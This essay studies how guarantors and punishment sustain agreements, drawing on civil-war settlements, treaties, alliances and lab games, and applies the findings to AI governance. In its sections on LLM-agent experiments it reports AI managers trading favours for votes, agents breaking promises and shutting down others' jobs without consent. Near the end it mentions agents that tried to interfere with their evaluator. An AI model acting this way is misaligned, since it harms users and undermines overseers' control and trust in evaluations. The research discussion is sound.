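Between 1940 and 1990, 55% of wars between states ended in a negotiated settlement, but only 20% of civil wars did. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, attributes the gap to a commitment problem. States that make peace keep their armies, so a state whose enemy cheats is often no worse off than before. The parties to a civil war have to disband their separate forces to become one country again, and then neither side can punish a breach or survive an attack. Disarming in small steps only postpones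 this danger, since each side knows that the other can wait to attack.

An outside power could protect both sides until a new government and army exist. To test whether such guarantees help, Walter collected 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. She counted a settlement as successful only if the two sides had really bargained over it, the opposition survived as an organisation, and the peace lasted five years. She classed guarantees as weak (a foreign leader's public promise to intervene), moderate (at least 500 soldiers) or strong (at least 10,000). All six wars with a guarantee of any kind ended in a successful settlement, as did two of the 35 without one.

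Most of those 35 wars never reached serious talks, so there was nothing to guarantee. Walter therefore repeated the comparison with only the 17 wars in which the parties negotiated. All six negotiations with a guarantee still succeeded, compared with two of the eleven without one. If guarantees had no effect and were distributed at random among the 17 wars, the chance that all six would be among the eight successes would be about 1 in 440. The two exceptions, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, fit her theory fairly well, because neither side in those wars had an organised army of its own to disband. Long and deadly wars were more likely to reach negotiations, but once talks had begun, length and death toll made no difference to the result.

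Six wars is a small number, and the perfect record depends on how Walter classified them. Chad's factions signed a settlement in August 1979 after Guinea, Benin and Congo promised a peacekeeping force. The force did not arrive on time, and the new government collapsed within months. Walter counts Chad as a war without a guarantee, but if a promise counts as a guarantee, this one failed. The five-year test is also generous. Lebanon's 1976 settlement passes it, although historians usually date the Lebanese civil war from 1975 to 1990. Sudan's 1972 settlement also passes, although it broke down in 1983.

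The guarantees varied a great deal in strength, and Walter noticed a pattern in what went with them.

| Settlement | Guarantor | Guarantee | What the parties kept or received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, 1958 | United States | 14,000 troops | Two seats each in a coalition cabinet |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | United States | Moderate | Extensive power-sharing |
| Sudan, 1972 | Ethiopia | The emperor's personal promise | A southern government with its own taxes, and half of the southern army command |
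| Lebanon, 1976 | Syria | A force of about 30,000 | A military settlement that left the political dispute alone |
| Zimbabwe, 1979 | Britain | 1,200 Commonwealth troops | Majority rule; 20% of lower-house seats and control of the air force for the white minority |
| Nicaragua, 1989 | United Nations and Venezuela | 260 unarmed peacekeepers and 800 paratroopers | Self-policed zones for the rebels and command of the army for the outgoing government |

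Parties that kept more of their own strength needed less outside help. Walter also found that demands to disarm often made the parties more afraid, and that letting each side keep weapons the other could see made them more willing to carry out the treaty. In her later book, *Committing to Peace*, Walter treats power-sharing as important alongside outside guarantees.

*Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* challenges Walter's claim that forceful outside guarantees are necessary. El Salvador and Guatemala give some grounds for doubting the claim, since both ended their wars in the 1990s with United Nations observers and police but no foreign army able to defeat either side.

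An AI agreement could resemble either kind of peace. If two states agree to stop training certain models, each keeps its chips, engineers and existing systems, and could restart if it noticed in time that the other was cheating. This is closer to a peace between states, which often holds without a guarantor. If they agree to hand their chips to a joint project, they are closer to Walter's rebels, who give up their weapons before they learn whether the other side will keep its promise.

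### Where peacekeepers choose to go

Guarantors choose which agreements to back, and this selection effect can distort comparisons between guaranteed and unguaranteed agreements. Uganda's government and rebels signed a detailed accord in December 1985 and asked Kenya, Tanzania, Britain and Canada for a peacekeeping force. Britain and Canada declined, and the parties never carried out the terms. Walter attributes the failure to the lack of a guarantor, but Britain and Canada may have declined because they expected the accord to fail.

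Selection can make peacekeepers look more or less effective than they are. Suppose that they always halve the risk of a new war, and that without them the risk is 20% in easy places and 60% in hard ones. If they go only to the easy places, war returns in 10% of the places that have them and 60% of the others, so they appear to cut the risk by five-sixths. If they go only to the hard places, the figures are 30% and 20%, so they appear to raise the risk by half.

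As a second check on selection, Walter read the record of each negotiation. If the settlements would have succeeded without guarantees, the parties should have signed once they had settled their political differences. Instead they usually left security until last and found it the hardest issue. Robert Mugabe, who led one of the rebel movements in Zimbabwe, called the troops stationed around his fighters' assembly points "the really vital element". This is good evidence that the parties wanted guarantees, but weaker evidence that outsiders were not picking the easier cases.

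Fortna, in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004), dealt with the problem more directly. She studied where international personnel tend to go after civil wars, then compared how long peace lasted with and without them, allowing for conditions that might affect both the decision to send peacekeepers and the difficulty of keeping the peace. She concluded that peacekeeping makes an important contribution to stability. However, her method can only allow for measured conditions, and no dataset includes a diplomat's private judgement that the leaders on both sides are tired of fighting.

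Fortna's companion article, *Interstate Peacekeeping*, applies the same approach to wars between states and also finds a significant effect. Rival AI states are more like these countries than like the factions in a civil war, because each side keeps its own army throughout. Peacekeepers between states are usually far too weak to stop a determined attack. They can watch a border, settle small incidents and show who moved first, but they depend on the consent of their hosts. In 1967 Egypt told the United Nations force in Sinai to leave, and war with Israel began within weeks.

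Later researchers have studied what kind of mission works. Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2016) pointed out that earlier studies recorded only whether a United Nations mission was present, which is of little use to anyone planning one. They counted personnel by type and argued that both the number and the type affect how long peace lasts. Fewer researchers have studied the decision to offer a guarantee. In the doctoral dissertation *Window for Peace*, Dwyer (2017) observed that, twenty years after Walter's article, nobody had systematically studied how guarantees come about.

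### Treaties with and without penalties

Peacekeeping is a costly form of enforcement that states rarely use. Far more treaties rely on reports, committees or complaints, and some allow financial penalties or expulsion. Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and their co-authors compared these designs in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022, drawing on 224 studies of treaties among more than two countries. The treaties covered the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea, security, and trade and finance.

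In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman report that only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved what their drafters intended. Treaties in the other five fields either had no measurable effect or had too little good research to judge them by. The worst results came from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, after which child labour tended to rise. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them. A government could sign an AI safety treaty for the same reason.

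Outside trade and finance, they found that an enforcement mechanism was the only design choice that showed promise. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This is discouraging for proposals that rely only on AI powers inspecting one another. But few of these treaties resemble a bargain between armed rivals, where a state that discovers cheating can respond on its own. Verification probably matters more when someone is ready to act on the result.

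The method limits what these findings can show. The studies measured outcomes ranging from tariffs to disease, so the team converted each result into a z-statistic, an estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty. A large z-statistic can mean a large effect or a small one measured very precisely. The studies can also be wrong. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, warn that two things can rise together over decades without either causing the other. Conditions in one year also resemble those in the year before, which can make an accidental link look statistically significant.

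Selection affects treaties too. States may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply, and the penalties would then appear to cause compliance that would have happened anyway. Trade treaties are also easier to enforce because each party can hurt a violator by closing its own market. The World Trade Organization has no force of its own. Its panels decide who broke the agreement, and the injured country imposes the tariffs. The success of trade treaties is therefore better evidence for self-enforcing agreements with a common judge than for a strong guarantor.

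Treaties also seemed to work less well when more countries negotiated them, perhaps because the drafters had to weaken the terms to satisfy everyone. This is a problem for AI because a bargain among two or three leading powers would be easier to write, but an enforcer that relies on force needs at least four members to be safe.

### Alliances as promises with no guarantor

Military alliances show how states behave without a guarantor. Researchers' estimates of how often allies keep their promises differ widely.

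| Study | Period | Share of alliances honoured when war came |
|---|---|---|
| Two studies from the 1980s | Nineteenth and twentieth centuries | 23% and 27% |
| Leeds, Long and Mitchell | 1816–1945 | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | 50% (41% for defence pacts) |
| Chiba, Johnson and Leeds | About two hundred years | About two-thirds |

Early studies counted only whether a state joined its ally's war. The first jump came when Leeds, Long and Mitchell, in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000), checked what each state had promised, because many treaties apply only to certain enemies or regions and some do not require fighting at all. For example, the American commitment under the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization covered only communist aggression, so the United States did not break that treaty by staying out of the 1971 war between India and Pakistan.

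When Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann extended the count past 1945, the share of alliance commitments honoured fell to half. By their data, the United States had honoured none of its commitments since the Second World War. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, finds this hard to reconcile with how long most American alliances have lasted. Part of the explanation is that the usual method counts an alliance as honoured only if the ally enters the war, so it leaves out help that stops short of fighting, such as the military measures the United States took during the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis.

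A more serious problem is that researchers can score an alliance only when a war tests it, so an alliance that deters every attacker never enters the data. Suppose 80 of 100 alliances are reliable, and enemies attack a tenth of the reliable ones and half of the unreliable ones. The data would then contain 8 honoured alliances and 10 broken ones, a success rate of 44%, although the true rate is 80%.

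The newest estimate is slightly more encouraging. In *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) estimate that states honoured about two-thirds of their alliance commitments, based on updated records and several sets of coding rules. They still found lower reliability after 1945, especially among alliances of several states, but a few closely related cases account for the drop. Two-thirds would be a poor rate for a state deciding whether to trust an AI agreement if a single betrayal could leave it permanently behind.

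IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, from a University of California institute that studies conflict, reports research by the political scientists Nieman and Gibler. They found that a state's reliability as an ally depends on its strategic situation and its opportunities to back out, rather than on its domestic institutions. The alliance data therefore give little support to the assumption, in Forethought's proposal for an AI project run by a coalition of democracies, that such governments would restrain one another. If Nieman and Gibler are right, a coalition would do better to make defection difficult than to choose its members by their constitutions.

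### Guarantors who stand outside the quarrel

All of Walter's guarantors came from outside the country at war, and nearly all were much stronger than the people they were policing. The United States could overpower the Dominican Republic, and Ethiopia was far stronger than Sudan's factions. Walter argues that a guarantor needs enough force to punish whichever side cheats, a self-interested reason to keep its word, and a visible way to show that it will. The guarantor did not have to be neutral. Britain's sympathy for the white minority in Zimbabwe probably helped by making the weaker side feel safer.

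The guarantors' strength did little harm in most of these cases because they had little to gain from ruling. Britain wanted to be rid of its Rhodesian problem, and Venezuela did not want to control Nicaragua. Syria, by contrast, had a strong interest in Lebanon, its smaller neighbour, and kept troops there until 2005, long after the emergency that brought them in. Walter's five-year test counts Syria's intervention as a success but does not measure the harm it did to the Lebanese.

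No state is in this position toward the United States and China. No outsider could defeat either one, and both can veto any United Nations Security Council peacekeeping mission. A state or company that became strong enough to punish them would have won the AI race, and would have far more to gain from ruling than Venezuela had in Nicaragua. The high success rate of guaranteed settlements is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI bargain between the two would hold. The record of interstate peacekeeping is more relevant, since weak observers seem to help strong parties who already want peace.

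The statistics apply more directly to weaker parties. Two smaller states competing over AI could ask the United States or China to guarantee an agreement between them, perhaps by threatening to cut off the chips or models that both rely on. Either guarantor would be strong enough to make the agreement hold, but the two states would have to consider whether it would use its position to dominate them, as Syria did in Lebanon, or step back, as Britain did in Zimbabwe.

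## Experiments with people and AI agents on central punishment

Guarantors choose which agreements to back, so researchers studying real peace settlements cannot fully separate a guarantor's effect from its preference for easy or hard cases. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing which groups get a punisher. Most use games like the one in de Figueiredo and Weingast's model, where each player gains by holding back but the group loses. The stakes are small, but researchers can compare how players respond to the same temptation with and without penalties.

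### Promises and fines

Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are only words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this claim in experiments with small groups of people. In each round, every player split an allowance of tokens between a safe investment, which paid five cents a token, and a shared resource. Like a fishery, the resource gave lower returns as the group used it more heavily. Any one player could gain by using it more, but if everyone did, they all earned less.

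Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, reported the following results with 25 tokens per player, as shares of the most the group could have earned together.

| What the players could do | Share of the maximum | Broken promises |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% | – |
| Talk before every round | 62% | 13% |
| Fine one another | 39%, but fees and fines cancelled the gain | – |
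| Talk once, then fine | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines | – |
| Write their own agreement and fines (four groups) | 93% | 4% |
| Decline to write one (two groups) | 56% | 42% |

Talk alone made a large difference, although nothing enforced the promises. Players could see that the group's total was too high, but not who had cheated. They scolded the unknown "scumbucket", and cheats usually went back to the agreed level. With an allowance of only 10 tokens, groups that could talk earned close to 100% of the maximum, up from 37%, and players broke 5% of their promises. With 25 tokens, each player had more to gain from cheating, and they cheated more often. Hobbes's claim that promises are worthless without enforcement was therefore wrong about these players, but it came closer to the truth as the temptation grew. A race for an irreversible lead offers far more to gain from cheating than this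 experiment did.

Fines without an agreement were mostly wasteful. A player could pay between 5 and 20 cents to fine another player between 10 and 80 cents, and players did so often. Most fines hit the heaviest users of the resource, but a few looked like blind revenge by fined players against light users who seemed likely to have fined them. Fines helped much more once the players had talked about what the fines were for. This fits Weingast's view that people can restrain a violator only if they agree beforehand on what counts as a violation.

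The groups that wrote their own agreements did best, but there were only four of them. Players who could agree on rules may already have been more cooperative, so the fines probably explain only part of the difference.

Players in de Figueiredo and Weingast's model stop contributing forever after a single breach, but Ostrom's players complained, imposed a fine and carried on. That makes cooperation less fragile, but it also means that a cheat can expect forgiveness. Costly punishment such as fines clearly raises cooperation in the laboratory, but Guala (2010) finds little support for it in the history of communities that manage a common resource. Their institutions usually rely on methods that demand little of those who use them and on the expectation that the same people will go on dealing with one another.

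### Choosing to live under punishment

In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let players choose between two groups. Members of both could contribute to a common project that paid everyone equally, and they could see what the others had given. Only one group let members pay to penalise free-riders. Bownds (2006) quotes the researchers' conclusion that the group with sanctions was the "undisputed winner". Players avoided it at first, but eventually the group without sanctions emptied.

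By the final rounds of the experiment, 92.9% of the players had chosen the group with sanctions, and contributions averaged 18.3 out of 20 tokens. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives these figures for comparison with its own experiment. In a commentary on the earlier experiment, Henrich (2006) explains how such a shift can happen. People copy those who are doing well, many of whom owe their success to being in a cooperative group, and some people move to the better group.

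This is encouraging evidence that people will accept penalties voluntarily. However, the penalties came from fellow members rather than a central enforcer, and anyone could leave freely after a single round, which a state that had handed its chips to a common AI project could not do.

Players can also pay in advance for a common punisher, much as taxpayers fund a police force. Experiments have found that players establish one only if it also penalises people who contribute to the project but not to the punisher's upkeep. Congress under the Articles of Confederation could not penalise states that failed to fund it, and it ran short of money.

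Unlike Gürerk's players, who chose between existing groups, Hobbes's people start with nothing. In *An experimental investigation of Hobbesian jungles*, Powell and Wilson (2008) created a laboratory state of nature to see how efficiently people would produce in it and to examine the economist James Buchanan's conjecture that people would agree unanimously to a contract against theft. Unanimity is a demanding condition because even the most successful thief must agree. When other experimenters let players in a similar setting form smaller alliances and pool their resources, cooperation did not increase, and conflict may have become worse.

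Another branch of this research adds a ruler. Some economic theories predict that a "dictator" or "government agent" who makes choices for everyone can move an economy out of anarchy and leave people better off. Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, designed an experiment to test this. Such a ruler is useful if it chooses well, which depends largely on what it stands to gain.

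In the bribery game, which Michael Muthukrishna and co-authors published in 2017, one player acts as leader and can punish those who contribute too little, but the others can offer the leader a bribe. Contributions fell when bribes were possible. Giving the leader more power to punish also lowered them, although it usually raises contributions in games without bribery. This is a small version of the guarantor dilemma, since a stronger leader makes the bargain worse.

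### A simulated Leviathan

Computer agents have played Ostrom's game since the 1990s. She reports that Peter Deadman programmed simple agents with rules of thumb like those her players used, and that the agents overused the shared resource in much the same way. Newer studies use language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to choose each agent's actions.

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Leviathan*, placed nine agents running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in a simulated world. Each began with ten units of land and two of food, and ate one unit of food a day. An agent could farm, trade, rob another agent or give something away, though none ever gave anything away. The victim of a robbery could resist or concede. If it resisted, its chance of winning depended on the two agents' strength. If it conceded, the robber became its superior, and could take from it freely but was supposed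 to protect it from others.

In all four runs of the basic version, every agent ended up under a single ruler, which took 21 days in one run. Across 85 runs, including altered versions, robbery fell from 39% of actions before a ruler emerged to 4% afterwards. Robberies that the victim resisted fell from 31% to 1%, farming rose from 48% to 74%, and trade rose from 13% to 23%.

The rules largely determined the outcome. Submission was permanent, and a superior who submitted to someone else brought along all its subordinates, so hierarchies could merge but never split. A single ruler was therefore the only arrangement that could not change further. Subordinates also could not refuse when their superior robbed them, so the figures could not include resistance to the ruler. The experiment could not test Locke's objection that a people may need to remove a bad ruler.

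The simulation is better evidence for the early part of Hobbes's story, in which agents that keep losing fights seek protection. Even there, each agent's written instructions described a desire for peace and stability that grew out of the need to survive. GPT-3.5's training data probably also included a good deal of political philosophy.

### Managers that trade favours

Later studies tested more models and gave agents more ways to misbehave. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had agents choose between groups, as in Gürerk's experiment, with seven agents at a time over 15 rounds. Each round, every agent had 20 tokens it could contribute, and the experimenters multiplied each group's total contributions by 1.6 and shared the result equally among its members. In the group with sanctions, an agent could pay one token to add one token to another's earnings or take away three.

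Conventional language models did about as well as people. Agents running on Meta's Llama 3.3 gave 18.7 tokens on average and chose the group with sanctions 99.6% of the time. Models trained to reason at length before answering did worse. OpenAI's o1-mini gave 5.4 tokens and chose that group only 28% of the time, often explaining that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. People punished more than they rewarded, by 1.66 to 1, while every model rewarded more than it punished. Agents like these might punish less readily than people do, but companies have since replaced all these models with far more capable ones.

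*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a more discouraging result for punishment between equals. In its game, the chance to punish raised people's final-round contributions by about twelve tokens but lowered AI agents' by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Agents punished in one round were no more likely to punish in the next.

A central punisher is closer to a guarantor. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) made one agent in each group of five the manager. Only the manager could see what each agent contributed. Each round, the manager could spend up to ten tokens on punishments, with each token doing three tokens of damage, and up to ten more on rewards. In most versions, the group elected a manager every five rounds, after speeches and private messages. The study used six models, including GPT-4o, Anthropic's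 Claude Sonnet 4.5, xAI's Grok 3 and Alibaba's Qwen Plus.

Agents running on Grok contributed something in only 16% of their turns without a manager, but in every turn with any kind of manager. Seyedin and colleagues attribute this to the threat of punishment, but the agents with managers could also talk, while those in the 16% comparison could not. In a separate test, talk without any manager raised Grok's figure from 4.5% to 95%. Qwen reached 62% with talk alone and between 56% and 76% with talk and a manager. In groups made up of a single model, talk may therefore account for most of the increase in contributions, as it did for Ostrom's players.

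The manager mattered more in groups that mixed different models. Groups that combined five of the six models all cooperated almost fully under an elected manager. When the researchers removed the manager and left the agents free to talk, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every group that included Qwen and barely fell in the one group without it.

The managers were also open to corruption. When the job paid a salary of five tokens a round, agents running on five of the six models offered private favours in exchange for votes. Claude and Qwen had already done so without a salary, and only GPT-4o never did. The parties kept 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace. Voters rarely removed a manager. Single-model groups kept their first manager in every election, and mixed groups replaced theirs in only 4 of 48 elections, because the opposition split its votes among several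 challengers.

Some AI agents broke more promises when punishment was secret. When the manager announced and explained each punishment, agents running on Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never broke a promise about what they would contribute. When punished agents did not know who had punished them or why, these models broke between 2% and 4.3% of their promises. Qwen broke about a fifth of its promises either way. An AI inspectorate that explained its penalties publicly might get more honest behaviour from its members, although these differences are small and come from five runs of each version.

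### A safety lead

Some teams of AI agents with no punisher neglect a shared duty even though their interests don't conflict. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which one agent managed eight programmers. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both, so the agents had to choose.

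Teams usually made worse choices than a single agent using the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases that the software caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gaps were 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for two less capable models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A team's behaviour is therefore hard to predict from that of its members.

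On the sepsis task, teams did worse than single agents mainly because each agent kept to its own part of the work. Averaged over the five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help, and telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap.

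Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. The most reliable remedy combined a lead with a statement of the safety goals, which the manager wrote before dividing the work. The lead never had to punish anyone, because the other agents had no reason to resist it. The result is therefore useful to a company or joint project that already has a common purpose, but we can learn little from it about governments that would hide their files from an inspector.

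### One shared agent or one for each user

Agents that serve different people resemble rival powers more closely. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied users competing for a shared resource, such as an overnight computing budget or appointments at a full clinic. It compared one coordinator acting for all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent.

The coordinator usually did better than the teams. With the computing budget, coordinators running on Claude Opus 5 completed 64% of the most valuable work that the budget allowed. Teams reached 30% when their agents could message one another and 7% when they could not. Larger teams did worse partly because many agents never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

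Agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models instead used force, shutting down or shrinking other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 agents never did this. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a powerful state might think that coercing others is good for everyone, but the users whose jobs were shut down would disagree.

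Paliskara and colleagues then added a team lead, an agent with no jobs of its own. In one version only the lead could start or stop jobs, and in another it could just advise. Teams with either kind of lead did better than leaderless teams at every size. When the lead was also told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single coordinator. The advisory lead's success supports the idea that a centre can sometimes be useful without any power of enforcement.

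A lead was not the best solution in every setting. In another experiment, personal assistants placed group orders and bookings, and often paid before reading a message containing a user's request. The researchers reran cases in which the team had ignored the request. Letting only a lead pay helped no more than rerunning the cases unchanged, with Opus 5 teams honouring the request in 47% and 46% of reruns respectively. A software rule that blocked payment until the paying agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73%. At the clinic, better instructions alone raised the share of urgent patients whom Opus 5 teams booked in time, without leaving a displaced patient unbooked, from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% with the coordinator.

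The coordinator had no interests of its own and saw every request. A real central body would have staff, funders and favoured members, and its members would hide things from it. The study therefore measures how much a group loses by acting separately, but not how much of that loss an imperfect central body would recover.

### Changes of model and prompt

Researchers tested some of these findings by changing the model, the wording or the rules.

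| Finding | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents end up under one ruler (Dai and colleagues) | Group size, aggressiveness and greed | Little effect |
| The same | Memory, and how predictable the agents' choices were | A memory of only one day, or more predictable choices, delayed a single ruler or prevented one |
| Agents join a group with sanctions and cooperate (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues) | Model | Held for conventional models, often failed for reasoning models |
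| The same | Wording and payoffs, for two models | Each model kept its pattern |
| Punishment does not raise agents' contributions (*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*) | Model size, and the name for the penalty | Held |
| A salary leads managers to trade favours for votes (Seyedin and colleagues) | Model | Held for five of six |
| A safety lead with written goals closes the gap between teams and single agents (Srinivasan and colleagues) | Five Claude models and several tasks | Mostly held, but only in part for Opus 4.6 on the news task |
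| One shared agent does better than separate agents (Paliskara and colleagues) | Up to five models in four settings | Usually held, but better instructions reversed it at the clinic |

Small differences between results deserve little weight. When Seyedin and colleagues ran groups of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with no manager and no communication in two experiments, the agents contributed in 96% of turns in one and 55.5% in the other. Telling agents that the other players were people, AI systems or a mixture made almost no difference for five of the six models.

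Dai and colleagues used only one model, so their study doesn't show whether current models would submit to a ruler in the same way. There is stronger evidence for combining a safety lead with written goals, which helped with models of very different ability, though all of them came from Anthropic.

### The experimenter as guarantor

In nearly all these games, the experimenter's software enforces the rules, so the players have a guarantor that rival AI powers lack. When one of Ostrom's players imposed a fine, the computer deducted it, and the target could not refuse to pay the way West Virginia and Poland did. Even her groups without fines relied on the experimenter to pay out what each player had earned.

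The software also protects the players from their punisher. Seyedin's managers could trade favours, but they could not cancel an election, raise their own salary or spend more than their budget. They also could not keep the tokens they took from others, whereas the centre in de Figueiredo and Weingast's model can. The leader in the bribery game could sell its decisions but could not use the bribes to change the rules. These games are partial exceptions because their punishers misused the power they had, though they did not seize more.

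Most designs also rule out an irreversible lead. Gürerk's and Seyedin's players received the same allowance every round, regardless of past results. A player who fell behind could always catch up, and a cheater always had to face the others again. Dai's agents could accumulate land, but submission was permanent, so they could not overthrow a ruler who had accumulated too much.

Experimenters could relax these protections by letting a manager keep the fines, spend them on more power to punish, and decide whether to hold the next election. The other players could then pay to resist, with less chance of success as the manager grew stronger. This would test Madison's claim that members can restrain a centre if they act together in time. Software would still have to run the contest fairly, but the experiment would no longer rely on the enforcer staying within its limits.

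Until then, the experiments apply best to AI firms under one government, whose courts can enforce penalties as the experimenter did. For rival states, the most relevant results are those in which cooperation did not depend on penalties. For example, Ostrom's players kept their promises after talking, and Paliskara's agents took advice from a lead without power.

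## What AI firms and governments do now

AI companies under one government have a common enforcer, and in June 2026 the American government showed how quickly it could act. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Ten days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic, a leading developer, to withdraw its two most capable models.

### Nineteen days without two models

The order instructs the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The agencies must then design a framework through which a developer may ask whether an unreleased model is powerful enough to qualify. The government could have access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before release. The framework is voluntary on paper. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the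 NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", but adds that the benchmark would provide the groundwork a mandatory system would need.

The president had little choice about the disclaimer, because he could not lawfully require companies to get permission unless an existing or new statute authorized it, according to the legal site Just Security. The site expected the courts to block any attempt.

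On 12 June, the Commerce Department instead applied export controls to Claude Fable 5, the public version of a model called Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using the model. Anthropic withdrew the model altogether, probably because it could not easily tell which of its online customers were foreign.

An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog finds export law a strained basis for this. Under the "deemed export" rule, letting a foreigner see controlled technology counts as exporting it, even inside the United States. But a model's answers do not exist until somebody asks for them, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access to technology does not count as a release. The department could in principle have put the model itself on its list of controlled items, but the category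 that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

A court might have needed months to settle these questions, but Anthropic's models were available again on 1 July, after 19 days. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations.

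The two cases are good evidence that the American government can still control its leading AI companies. The EU's fines and withheld funds took almost a year to bring about a new law in Poland, while the Commerce Department got its way with Anthropic almost at once. But the evidence comes from one summer and from companies that depended on American courts, customers and data centres, so it doesn't show whether a company with far more capable AI would give in as readily.

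### Licences without published rules

A Lawfare analysis from October 2026 calls the result a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* considers the administration's framework "voluntary" in name only, and says the administration reportedly finished it in early August but declined to publish it. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

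The June action looked arbitrary even to people who want stricter control of AI. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes that the trigger was apparently an Amazon report that someone had got around the model's safeguards, not a formal test or an agreed threshold. The model was already on sale, so customers lost something they were using. The government's relations with Anthropic were already bad, and Transformer could not tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked.

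That uncertainty is the guarantor dilemma on a domestic scale. In de Figueiredo and Weingast's model, members who cannot see the centre's evidence cannot tell a just fine from theft. Similarly, when the benchmark is classified and the framework unpublished, even a company that wants to comply cannot be sure what is expected, and neither can its competitors. OpenAI could not look up the rules to see whether Anthropic had broken them, and two weeks later it was negotiating its own release. American AI companies have no written limits on government comparable to the limits on kings that Weingast's Whigs and Tories could both defend.

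It is reasonable to keep the test questions secret, because a published benchmark of hacking ability could reveal to attackers what the security agencies know, and developers could train their models to do badly on it. These risks would not justify hiding who makes the decision, how long they have to make it, or how a company can appeal. A licensing law could set out all of these without revealing any test questions.

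Critics on the right, including the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argue that even a well-designed regulatory choke point will become a tool of political power for whichever administration inherits it. The institute would rather build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that has tested Anthropic and OpenAI models before release since 2024, with the companies' consent. Under one version of the idea, which would need no new law, companies would share any model with important new abilities a few weeks before release.

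This would give the government less power to abuse, but it would also leave it unable to stop a company that refused. The objection about abuse applies at least as well to the present arrangement, where officials already control the choke point and no statute limits how they use it.

The courts and Congress can still limit the government, and its need for AI companies also gives it a reason not to cripple them. Stratfor warns that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and give Chinese companies an advantage in developing and selling competing models. The government would need American AI companies less if it built its own advanced AI.

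### Why companies ask for an enforcer

Anthropic's safety policy used to commit it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whether or not anyone else did. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement, with more than 1,000 signatures, that cites this decision and accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

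The criticism is fair as a description, but the incentive is the same one every shirker faces in de Figueiredo and Weingast's first game. A company that pauses alone bears the full burden of the delay, while its rivals share the benefit and also catch up. This incentive also weakens any promise a company makes to itself, since the company writes the rule, judges whether it applies and can delete it.

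On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had resigned days earlier, warning about the race toward self-improving AI. Amodei pointed to the growing use of AI in AI research, and to an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face, in which AI agents went beyond their task and tried to interfere with the system that was evaluating them. He proposed action inside companies, then among companies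 and governments, and finally worldwide, including China.

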